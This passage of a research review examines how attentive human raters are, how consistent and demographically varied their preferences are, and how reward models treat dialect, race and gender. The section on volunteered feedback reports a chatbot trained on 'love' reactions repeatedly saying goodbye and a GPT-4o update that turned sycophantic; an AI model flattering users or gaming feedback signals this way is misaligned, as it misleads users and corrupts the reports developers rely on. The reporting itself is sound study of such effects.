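The most detailed record comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a study of 300 people recruited online. Each person judged ten preference pairs. The text stayed blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it, so software could record which words they uncovered, in what order and for how long. The resulting data set, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three participants.

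Participants reread some of the text in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases, the answer they rejected in 25% and the prompt in 26%. When they reread anything, they usually returned to their chosen answer last, perhaps to check it before submitting.

Participants read about 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompts. These figures likely understate how much they read, because a word counted as read only if the mouse stayed on it for at least 0.16 seconds, and readers pass over words like "a" and "the" faster than that. Most of the skipped words were near the ends of answers, and participants skipped about 39% more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose. de Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognise a weak answer early and stop reading it. A rater who keeps reading only as long as it might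 change the decision would also stop early.

The researchers then compared pairs of raters who had chosen the same answer with pairs who had not:

| | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between the prompt and the answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word (milliseconds) | 315 | 338 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

Raters who disagreed moved around more and read about 7% more slowly, which suggests they found the choice harder. They also went back and forth between the two answers more, while raters who agreed reread more in general. All these links are weak. If the tests used all of the roughly 3,000 judgements, the correlation between rereading and agreement is about 0.06, and the difference in reading time is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

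The share of words read was almost the same in both groups, so de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the labels. If the raters who skipped most had been choosing at random, they should have agreed with others less often. They may have read enough to decide, or they may have relied on a cue that other raters also used. For example, two raters who both pick the longer answer without reading it will agree. Agreement was low in any case, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

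Participants in this study probably paid more attention than most raters do. They were told to read both answers carefully, they knew the software was recording them, and some complained that using the mouse slowed them down. The researchers also left out the 1.9% of trials in which participants read less than a tenth of the words, although some of those may have been accidental clicks.

### Eye tracking in a laboratory and by webcam

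*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory. For each of 30 prompts, a participant read and rated two answers in turn, then picked the better one. All participants had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English, yet their eyes skipped about half of the words. Reading just over half of the words, as people did in PreferRead, may therefore be close to normal.

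Participants spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on chosen ones (0.2 standard deviations) and looked at each word slightly more often (0.17). The labels "chosen" and "rejected" come from the original data set, not from the participants' own choices. A computer model that predicts eye movements from text alone also gave longer reading times for the rejected answers (0.12), so part of the difference probably comes from how the answers were written.

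*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports the study closest to ordinary use. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, asked chatbots about topics they wanted to learn about. They either compared two answers side by side or rated one at a time, while software used a webcam to estimate where they were looking and recorded their mouse activity. The data cover 1,336 tasks by 59 workers.

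On average, these workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer, and they spent a larger share of their time near the beginning when the answer was longer. They read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right. Some workers read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all. Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking their eye-tracking data and the summaries they wrote of their conversations, so skimming may be more common among raters who have not passed such checks.

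Reading behaviour also helped to predict which answer a worker would choose. In 695 side-by-side tasks, models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, and a model that also used eye and mouse data was right 64% of the time. Chang and colleagues had picked that model's 50 most useful features using all of the data, including the parts they then tested it on, which can inflate its accuracy. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Workers tended to read further into the answer they preferred, but the recordings cannot show whether they kept reading because they liked it or liked it because they had read more of it.

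The answers in this study came from capable models and rarely contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice, so it was hard to predict from the text alone which answer people would prefer. In the worked model, raters also have the least reason to read pairs like these, because either choice is likely to be good.

### Reliability and consistency in the labels

Few data sets include recordings, but some identify raters or include several labels for the same pair, so researchers can check how often raters agree. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated a reliability score for each rater. Their method estimates the right label for every pair from all the raters' labels, uses those labels to estimate each rater's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The score is the average of a rater's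 chances of giving the right label in three cases, when the first answer is better, when the second is better and when they are tied. A rater who ignores the answers scores one third.

In MultiPref, a data set with 227 raters, the average score was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. In HelpSteer2, another data set, the average was 0.617, and scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for each pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. These scores therefore do not measure the reliability of six individual people.

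A reliability score is not a measure of attention. Suppose raters always give the right label when they read and otherwise choose one of the three labels at random. A score of 0.646 would then mean they read 47% of the time. But it could also mean they always read and disagree with the consensus in 35% of cases. Raters who all follow the same misleading cue can get high scores. The effect of weighting labels by such scores in training, as Huang and colleagues do, therefore depends on why raters disagree.

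Researchers can exclude differences between people by checking whether the same person gives the same rating twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PRISM, a data set of people's scores for chatbots' answers. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, 20% received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

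Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such labels reflect no settled preference. They draw on political surveys in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion. The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They concluded that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed four others to problems with the task. In one of these, an answer that merely repeated the prompt received scores of 47 and 1, and they suspect that the person did not read it carefully the first time.

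These classifications are based on the topics of the exchanges, since nobody recorded what the raters read. Ghafouri and colleagues consider inattention as a simpler explanation for inconsistent labels, but argue that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and depends on the wording and type of prompt. If they are right, a rater can read every word and still label inconsistently, so inconsistency doesn't show that attention was low.

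Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest another reason why the same person might judge differently at different times. Prolonged stress may change a rater's "state", which includes attention and mood, and so change which answers the rater rewards. Someone who labels disturbing material might carry the strain over to preference ratings, or the rating work might itself be distressing. Raters who work under the same conditions could shift in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree would not reveal the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested the five predictions they derive from this hypothesis, and their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation. Because the hypothesis concerns working conditions, it predicts a difference between demographic groups only if their conditions differ.

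### Why a short reading time does not prove inattention

Time is the easiest sign of attention to collect, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference data sets do not yet include it. Even where it is available, a fast choice may simply be an easy one. Psychologists often describe decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. In its simplest form, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average time to decide is

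$$T = T_0 \cdot \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{\Delta/2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $T_0$ is the time needed when the answers are equally good. If an even match takes 40 seconds, a gap of 2 takes about 30 and a gap of 4 about 19. The rater is equally careful each time but needs less evidence to be sure. Removing the fastest choices from a data set could therefore remove the clearest preferences along with the careless ones.

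People also differ in how quickly they read and decide. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar cases, such as choices by the same rater, and treats faster choices as stronger preferences. This worked on simulated data but poorly on MultiPref, possibly because the recorded time there included answering other questions and explaining choices. Agreement between raters was a better guide to the strength of a preference, and using it improved the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

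Older evidence from another task also suggests that time is a poor guide to quality. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) covers 674 workers who answered questions about what happened in videos. Those who took longer found slightly more of the correct labels (correlation 0.23), but the labels they gave were hardly more likely to be right (0.04).

Researchers who screen raters therefore tend to combine time with other signs. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), on the safety of AI-generated images, describes a process that flagged people who finished in under 20 minutes, failed attention checks, left few comments or rated inconsistently. The researchers then inspected the flagged cases by hand. They looked for people who spent less than 10 to 15 seconds on each item, apart from occasional long pauses, but could keep a rater's data if the comments were thoughtful.

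The time a rater spends on a comparison doesn't reliably show how much attention they paid. A rater reading in a second language may need more time to understand the same text, and a rater may leave a page open while doing something else. If raters spent less time on answers in a dialect, they might be skimming, but the answers might also be shorter or easier to choose between.

### Comparisons between groups

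*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes safety ratings of chatbot conversations, collected along with the raters' demographic details and the time they took. In one part of the data, 104 people each rated the same 350 conversations, so a comparison of reading time between groups would not depend on who saw which text. No published comparison of this kind has turned up. It would understate the difference if one group contained more skimmers, because the researchers had already removed 19 of the 123 people they recruited, some of them for finishing suspiciously fast.

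Two other studies of safety and offensive language do not compare how long different groups of raters spent on the task. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) breaks down ratings of offensive comments by raters' race, sex and age, but gives only an overall median time of 13 minutes for 50 comments, or about 16 seconds each. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that, when rating chatbot safety, women agreed with each other more than men did, and raters in the United States agreed with each other more than raters in India did. The lower agreement in some groups could reflect less attention or more varied opinions. The researchers left the analysis of timing for later work.

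The closest test of consistency by rater group comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who analysed harm ratings by 97 people in a data set called PluriHarms. For each person and each type of harm, they measured how much the ratings varied and divided this by the variation in a random selection of the same person's ratings. A value of 1 means that the person's ratings for one type of harm are as scattered as ratings picked at random. Demographic traits explained almost none of the differences between people:

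| Trait | Estimated difference | Range compatible with the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.04 | 0.00 to +0.09 |
| Black | +0.03 | −0.05 to +0.11 |
| White | −0.03 | −0.09 to +0.03 |
| Education | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Age | 0.00 | about 0.00 |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't specific to particular demographic groups, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable group difference. The range for Black raters extends to +0.11, while the remaining variation between individual raters has a standard deviation of only about 0.09. The measure is also rough, because a careful person who distinguishes mild from severe cases of the same type of harm will give scattered ratings too. And the raters were judging how harmful single prompts were, which may require a different kind of reading from choosing between two long answers.

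People who were more consistent than average rated prompts as more harmful than the others did, by 13 points out of 100. If a group was less consistent, for whatever reason, and also rated prompts as less harmful, giving its ratings equal weight would make the overall standard more permissive.

There is even less evidence on text groups. None of the recording studies varied the dialect of the prompts or answers. They also provide little evidence about non-native readers, because de Langis and colleagues accepted only native English speakers and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues required a high level of English. PreferRead includes its participants' race, sex and age, though the researchers did not use this information in their analysis. About 33 of the 300 participants were Black and 240 were white, so a comparison between these two groups would reliably detect only differences of about half a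 standard deviation or more.

A direct test would need new data, but existing methods would work. Researchers could write the same answers in standard English and in African American English, assign the versions at random, and use mouse tracking to see how much of each a rater reads. Comparing how each rater reads the two versions would account for differences in reading speed between raters. Some answers could contain a serious error near the end. A rater who finds the choice easy may decide before reaching the error in either version. But if raters miss the error more often in African American English, they are reading those answers less carefully or finding them harder to follow. A few comprehension questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

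## Who gives feedback and how their choices differ

In the worked model, a rater group's influence on the reward is proportional to its share of the labels times its attention. Losing influence harms a group only if its tastes differ from the others', and the harm grows with the difference. Suppose that two equally large groups have attention of 0.9 and 0.5 and choose at random when they skim. If careful readers pick an answer 52% of the time in the first group and 48% in the second, the answer wins 50.4% of all choices, compared with 50% if attention were equal. If the two figures are 80% and 20%, it wins 56%. When users volunteer feedback, the harm also depends on how often each group responds.

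### Differences between groups

The largest recent comparison, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), covers 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models and then picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers ranked 28 models with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups. The analysis did not compare preferences by sex.

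Ranks measure taste only roughly, because many lower-ranked models had almost the same score and a few choices could move a model several places. Participants also picked their own topics, so the age groups may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things.

The oldest participants declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest. They may have cared less about the differences between answers, or noticed fewer of them. If a developer discarded ties, the oldest group would provide only about 3% fewer labels per comparison than the youngest, so ties alone would hardly change the group's influence.

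PRISM, the data set in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores, covers more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models in English and score their answers in late 2023. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of these differences may be noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 participants were unstable.

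Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group picks a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from a sample chosen to resemble the US population, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited other participants. When only men picked, average satisfaction across the sample tended to be lower than when a representative group picked. When only white people picked, average satisfaction tended to be higher, but participants who were not white were less satisfied. Both are extreme cases of unequal influence, equivalent to giving everyone outside the group zero attention.

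The groups also differed in what they asked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. When people rate answers to their own prompts, as users do, and one group skims, the reward gaps shrink most on the topics that group asks about. Inattention by a rater group therefore has some of the same effects as inattention to a text group. In PRISM, however, the overlap between rater groups and topics was limited. When Kirk and colleagues clustered prompts with similar meanings, 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as a random selection would be.

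### Differences between individuals

Even within a group, people often disagree. In PRISM's US sample, a participant shown the most popular model alongside three others would prefer it only 45% of the time. Some of this disagreement may not reflect settled tastes, because a model's answers vary in quality from prompt to prompt and the same person can score similar answers differently.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared how people's values vary within and between countries in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, with four answers to each. Three answers expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from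 Meta's Llama model. The researchers scored each participant's values from their choices. Scores varied widely within every country, but the pattern was much the same in all five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the requests were not political.

The scores probably exaggerate how much individuals' values differ. The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. If the requests were evenly split between the two main value scales, the average American has only about three choices left on each. A careless participant who picked at random three times among answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1 would average at most one third or at least two thirds 74% of the time, and so could appear to have distinct values.

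Leaving out the ordinary answer also hides a difference between countries. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Tastes may differ, or the translations may have affected the answers' appeal. Inattention could produce the same pattern, because people who choose at random pick each of four answers 25% of the time. If Americans always read carefully and Indians had the same tastes, random choices in 72% of the Indian cases would explain the whole gap between the two countries. That is an extreme assumption, but the survey did not record whether participants read the answers, so the choices alone cannot rule out a smaller effect.

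In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model gains from learning one person's tastes. They trained one model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another that could also adapt to each participant's own ratings. In 2025, they had 530 of the original participants talk to both, without knowing which was which, and to the untuned model that both started from. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the untuned one and the individually adapted model 5.8 points above it. Most of the improvement therefore came from tastes that participants shared.

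Individual tastes may matter more than this result suggests. The median PRISM participant had provided only 19 comparisons, which is little data for learning a person's tastes. Participants' judgements were also noisy: the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. A third model received a description of the participant, in some cases just demographic details such as age and gender, and did worse than the untuned one. Much of that difference came from its shorter answers, so the result is weak evidence about how well demographics predict taste.

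Participants also shared a preference for longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first answer was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose it. The pooled model wrote longer answers, and its advantage shrank considerably once Kirk, Liu and colleagues adjusted for length. As with the preference for longer legal and clinical answers, this preference doesn't necessarily mean that participants were skimming.

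### When the answers are too alike

Differences in raters' tastes can affect a reward only if raters see answers that reflect those differences. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 models in the usual way. They found that 60–80% of the sets included no answer that favoured tradition, or none that favoured economic and physical security over self-expression. A rater who prefers such answers cannot choose one from those sets, however carefully they read.

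To test how this affects training, the researchers then replaced the raters with an AI judge that always chose the more traditional answer. When the judge chose between PRISM's original answers, a small Llama model trained on its choices gave a more traditional answer than the untrained model in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When the judge chose between four answers that a model had written to represent diverse values, the figure was 81%. If answers are nearly alike, unequal attention does little more to reduce a group's influence on values, because even raters who read carefully could express little of their taste by choosing between them. The group's attention matters more if a developer collects more varied answers.

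Meta used such varied answers to build Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour. To catch careless work, the researchers made 9.4% of training tasks attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant. A request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. The researchers removed raters who failed at least two tests, and let each group of up to 500 raters start the main work only when it had passed 85% of its tests.

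These tests mainly catch people who barely read. A rater who looks at only the first line of each answer can pass but may miss a serious error near the end. Each rater completed ten training tasks, so they would have seen about one test on average. The researchers also asked raters to explain some of their choices and checked samples of the explanations, and this check is harder to pass without reading. They removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. If such checks remove more people from one group than another, they raise the average attention of the remaining raters but also change each group's share of the labels. Zhang and colleagues had trouble matching their target population even with deliberate recruitment, and built separate subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

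### Feedback that users volunteer

A company can pay raters to label every pair it shows them, but users of a product usually ignore the feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers voted thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The votes came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the developers never voted.

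The developers' messages contained more signals. An automated analysis classified about 7% of turns as negative about the previous answer and 1% as positive, and it agreed with the researchers' judgement in 75% of the turns they checked. A developer who needs a correction has to write back, while a satisfied one can carry on working, so the larger number of negative comments does not mean that most answers were bad. People are therefore likely to give some kinds of feedback more often when they are unhappy.

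Other kinds of feedback record only approval. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart (a "love" reaction) on an answer, and about 0.1% of answers receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions. They treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, so a satisfied user who never reacts counted the same as an unhappy one. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach because a missing reaction does not necessarily mean disapproval and some kinds of answers attract more feedback than others.

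Han and colleagues combined the new reward with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on real users:

| Weight on predicted love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. The reward model therefore reflected when people react as well as what they like, and with the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking.

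The new reward also made the chatbot more cheerful for everyone, whatever they used it for, although few people provided the feedback behind it. Hearts rose by 28%, or 28 more per 100,000 answers. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which were already among the uses that attracted many hearts.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

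Paid raters can reward agreement too, but don't always. In *PRISM-X*, participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers, even after controlling for length. In the English part of Community Alignment, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. The raters, the prompts or the choice of answers may explain the difference, so it would be wrong to attribute sycophancy to volunteers alone.

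Public comparison sites get far more votes, because people go there to compare answers. The French government runs one called compar:IA, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of the same name. The site works much like Chatbot Arena. Between October 2024 and February 2026, it collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, mostly in French.

The site's users are not representative of the French public. Many schools and universities use it, and a national digital skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Other visitors tend to be already interested in AI. The site requires no account and collects no demographic information, so nobody can check which groups are underrepresented or give their votes more weight.

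Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may vote without reading both answers. The site may encourage this by revealing the models' names only after a visitor gives feedback. Someone who votes to learn the names or to complete a class exercise has no particular reason to vote carefully.

### Equal satisfaction, unequal approval

Votes can mislead a developer even if everyone reads carefully. Suppose that two groups of users are equally happy with a chatbot and like 70% of its answers. Members of the first group vote on 2% of answers, whether they like them or not. Members of the second vote on 1% of the answers they like and 3% of those they dislike. For every 10,000 answers that each group receives, the developer sees:

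| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Measured approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Second group | 70 | 90 | 44% |

The developer would wrongly conclude that the chatbot serves the second group much worse. In general, if a share $s$ of a group is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at rates $u$ and $d$, measured approval $m$ follows

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \ln\frac{u}{d}$$

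For the second group, the last term is the logarithm of one third, or −1.10. It lowers the measured log-odds for every answer by the same amount, so it cancels out when the developer compares two answers to the same prompt from that group. If voting habits depend only on whether a user is satisfied, a reward model that scores each group's prompts separately would still have the right reward gaps between answers.

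The error matters when a reward model treats a difference in voting habits as a difference in the quality of the answers. Suppose the chatbot writes in a dialect mainly for the second group. Answers in the dialect then receive more negative votes, and the reward model may learn to give the dialect itself a lower score. If it lowers that score by the full 1.10 and $\beta$ is 1, a policy that used the dialect in half of its answers to a prompt would use it in only a quarter after training, even though users liked those answers as much as the others.

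A group can also lose influence by voting less often. Suppose both groups send the same prompts, but 80% of the first group like short answers and 60% like detailed ones, while the second group has the opposite tastes. If the groups are equally large and vote equally often, both kinds of answer get 70% approval. If the second group votes half as often, whether pleased or not, short answers get 73% approval and detailed ones 67%, and the reward for short answers is 0.32 higher. A group that both votes rarely and skims loses influence for both reasons.

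Complaining more often does not necessarily help a group get the answers it prefers. Suppose the second group in this example votes at a rate of 1% when pleased and 3% when displeased, while the first always votes at 2%. Approval then falls to 58% for short answers and 59% for detailed ones. Both look worse than they are, but the votes barely favour either.

To apply these calculations to real groups, a developer would need voting rates by demographic group, separately for satisfied and dissatisfied users. Nam et al. and Han et al. give rates only for their users as a whole, and compar:IA does not collect them by demographic group. The closest evidence is about what people use chatbots for. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), the odds that a regular user turned to a chatbot for personal or emotional support fell by 26% with every ten years of age and were 32% lower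 for men than for women. If Meta's users are similar, younger people and women may leave more of the hearts, since hearts are common in such conversations. But the survey did not ask about reactions, and a group that has more emotional conversations might still react less often in them.

A developer could measure the rates directly by asking a random sample of users for their demographic details and their opinion of a randomly chosen answer. Comparing these opinions with the same users' voluntary votes would show which groups don't vote, and whether this happens when they like an answer or when they dislike it.

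## Reward models tested on dialect, race and gender

Skimming and uneven voting harm a group only if they change what the reward model learns. Researchers can test for this by changing the dialect of a text, or the race or gender it mentions, and comparing the rewards. Several such tests since 2025 have found differences. But nobody recorded how carefully these models' raters had read, so the pattern of the differences is the only clue to their cause.

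### Lower accuracy in African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They took RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts each paired with a better and a worse answer, and removed examples containing computer code, which left 1,843. Software then translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using 20 rules, half for grammar and half for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

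A reward model gets an example right if it gives the better answer the higher reward. All 17 models got fewer examples right after translation. Their accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the fall was statistically significant in 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave the higher reward to a refusal in standard English, but to the answer "1234" in the dialect.

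The dialect may not account for the whole drop. Speakers of African American English rated social media posts rewritten with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Some translated answers contain odd spellings such as "divusity" for "diversity". In the PIN example, the software changed several words of the refusal ("deh owner of deh device") but nothing in the other answer, "1234", so only the better answer became harder to read. Mire and colleagues also assume that the better answer in standard English is still better in the dialect, and they checked this only to a limited extent.

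They then compared each answer with its own translation, to see which version got the higher reward. They did the same with 2,365 texts that people had written in African American English, mostly tweets, and that other people had rewritten in standard English. The two sets gave very different results:

| | Translated by software | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that scored standard English higher | 17 | 6 |
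| Reward models that scored African American English higher | 0 | 9 |
| No significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Average advantage of standard English (standard deviations) | 0.68 | −0.07 |

The tweets had no prompts and don't resemble a chatbot's answers, so the type of text may explain part of the contrast. Even so, the clear preference for standard English appears only where software wrote the dialect.

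With the translated texts, the dialect of the prompt hardly mattered. The standard English answer scored higher by an average of 0.62 standard deviations when the prompt was in standard English, and by 0.57 when it was in African American English. A policy trained on these rewards would therefore tend to answer in standard English whichever dialect the user wrote in. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English.

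### Bonuses that cancel in training

In a later study, *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, pairing both versions of each problem with the same correct answer. On average, the reward for the standard English version was 0.43 higher on algorithm problems and 0.04 higher on mathematics, but 0.08 lower on logic and 0.14 lower on planning. Every reward model favoured standard English on some kinds of problem and African American English on others. The differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

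Differences of this kind may have no effect on a policy. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only reward gaps, a reward model that added 5 points to every answer to prompts in one dialect would fit the labels equally well. To see what does have an effect, suppose that the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has three parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(y) + c(x) + t(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the answer, $c$ is a bonus that every answer to the prompt receives, and $t$ is a bonus for answers tailored to the group the prompt mentions. When training compares two answers to the same prompt, $c$ cancels, but $t$ remains because only one of the answers receives it.

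Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, an October study from Meta, measured both bonuses in one widely used reward model, from the company Skywork. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or a woman or a man. They kept the pairs where this should make no difference to the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. A small language model then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored each answer under both prompts. The analysis included only answers whose text needed no change to fit the other prompt. The table shows how much more reward an answer got under the white or male prompt:

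| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Answers written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

If tailoring made no difference, the two rows would be the same. The average of the rows is the constant bonus for white and male prompts, about 0.24 for both race and gender. Half the difference between the rows is the bonus for an answer written for the prompt it appears with, which is 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

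Only the tailoring bonus changes the policy, even though the constant bonus, at 0.24, is larger and looks more serious. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, one typical of answers to women and the other of answers to men, and the starting model gives each half the time. The answer typical for women scores 0.15 higher than the other under the female prompt and 0.15 lower under the male prompt. With the penalty $\beta$ at 1, the trained policy gives that answer to women 54% of the time and to men 46% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the figures are 81% and 19%.

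Demir and colleagues trained the small model against this reward model with GRPO, a method that scores a batch of answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the batch's average, so the constant bonus cancels there too. The model's answers earned more reward during training but also differed more between groups. AI judges found more stereotypes, differences in tone and unprompted remarks about race or gender. The starting model had been fine-tuned only on conversations that mentioned no people, so that fine-tuning was unlikely to have taught it to treat groups differently. The study used only one reward model, and others may have larger or smaller bonuses.

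A constant bonus matters if a developer compares rewards across prompts. For example, a developer who discarded all answers below a fixed reward would discard more of the answers to prompts that mention a black person or a woman, even if those answers were just as good.

The differences Elle found between the two versions of each problem could be constants of the same kind. The test used only one answer to each problem, so it cannot show whether the right answer's lead over a wrong one changed with the dialect. Elle also scored single words as replies to one fixed question, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than words found only in the standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Those gaps would affect training because the words answer the same prompt,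 but the words also differ in meaning, and few are sensible answers.

### Identity, opinions and images

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on questions and comments from Reddit, counting the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. They then put a sentence such as "I am a woman." at the start of one copy of an answer and "I am a man." at the start of another. A reward model trained on legal advice gave the copy with "I am a woman." the higher reward 90% of the time. It also favoured "I am black." over "I am white." in 79% of cases.

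These answers respond to the same question, so the difference would not cancel in training. The difference mattered less when the answers differed in quality. Putting "I am a man." before the better answer and "I am a woman." before the worse one lowered the reward model's accuracy by 9 points, and swapping the two sentences raised it by 6. In over 90% of cases, the model scored an answer higher with either sentence than with neither. It may therefore have learned that Reddit users like comments in which people say something about themselves.

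The Skywork reward model favoured prompts from white and male users, while the Reddit one favoured answers from black and female authors. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different data and the first marked the person asking while the second marked the person answering. They show how much a finding can depend on which person is marked. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) gives a similar warning about language models that make decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models over 40,000 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference, and being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

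*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions get higher rewards. It used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted each set of rewards into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall match with people's opinions depended mainly on which model was used, but the groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

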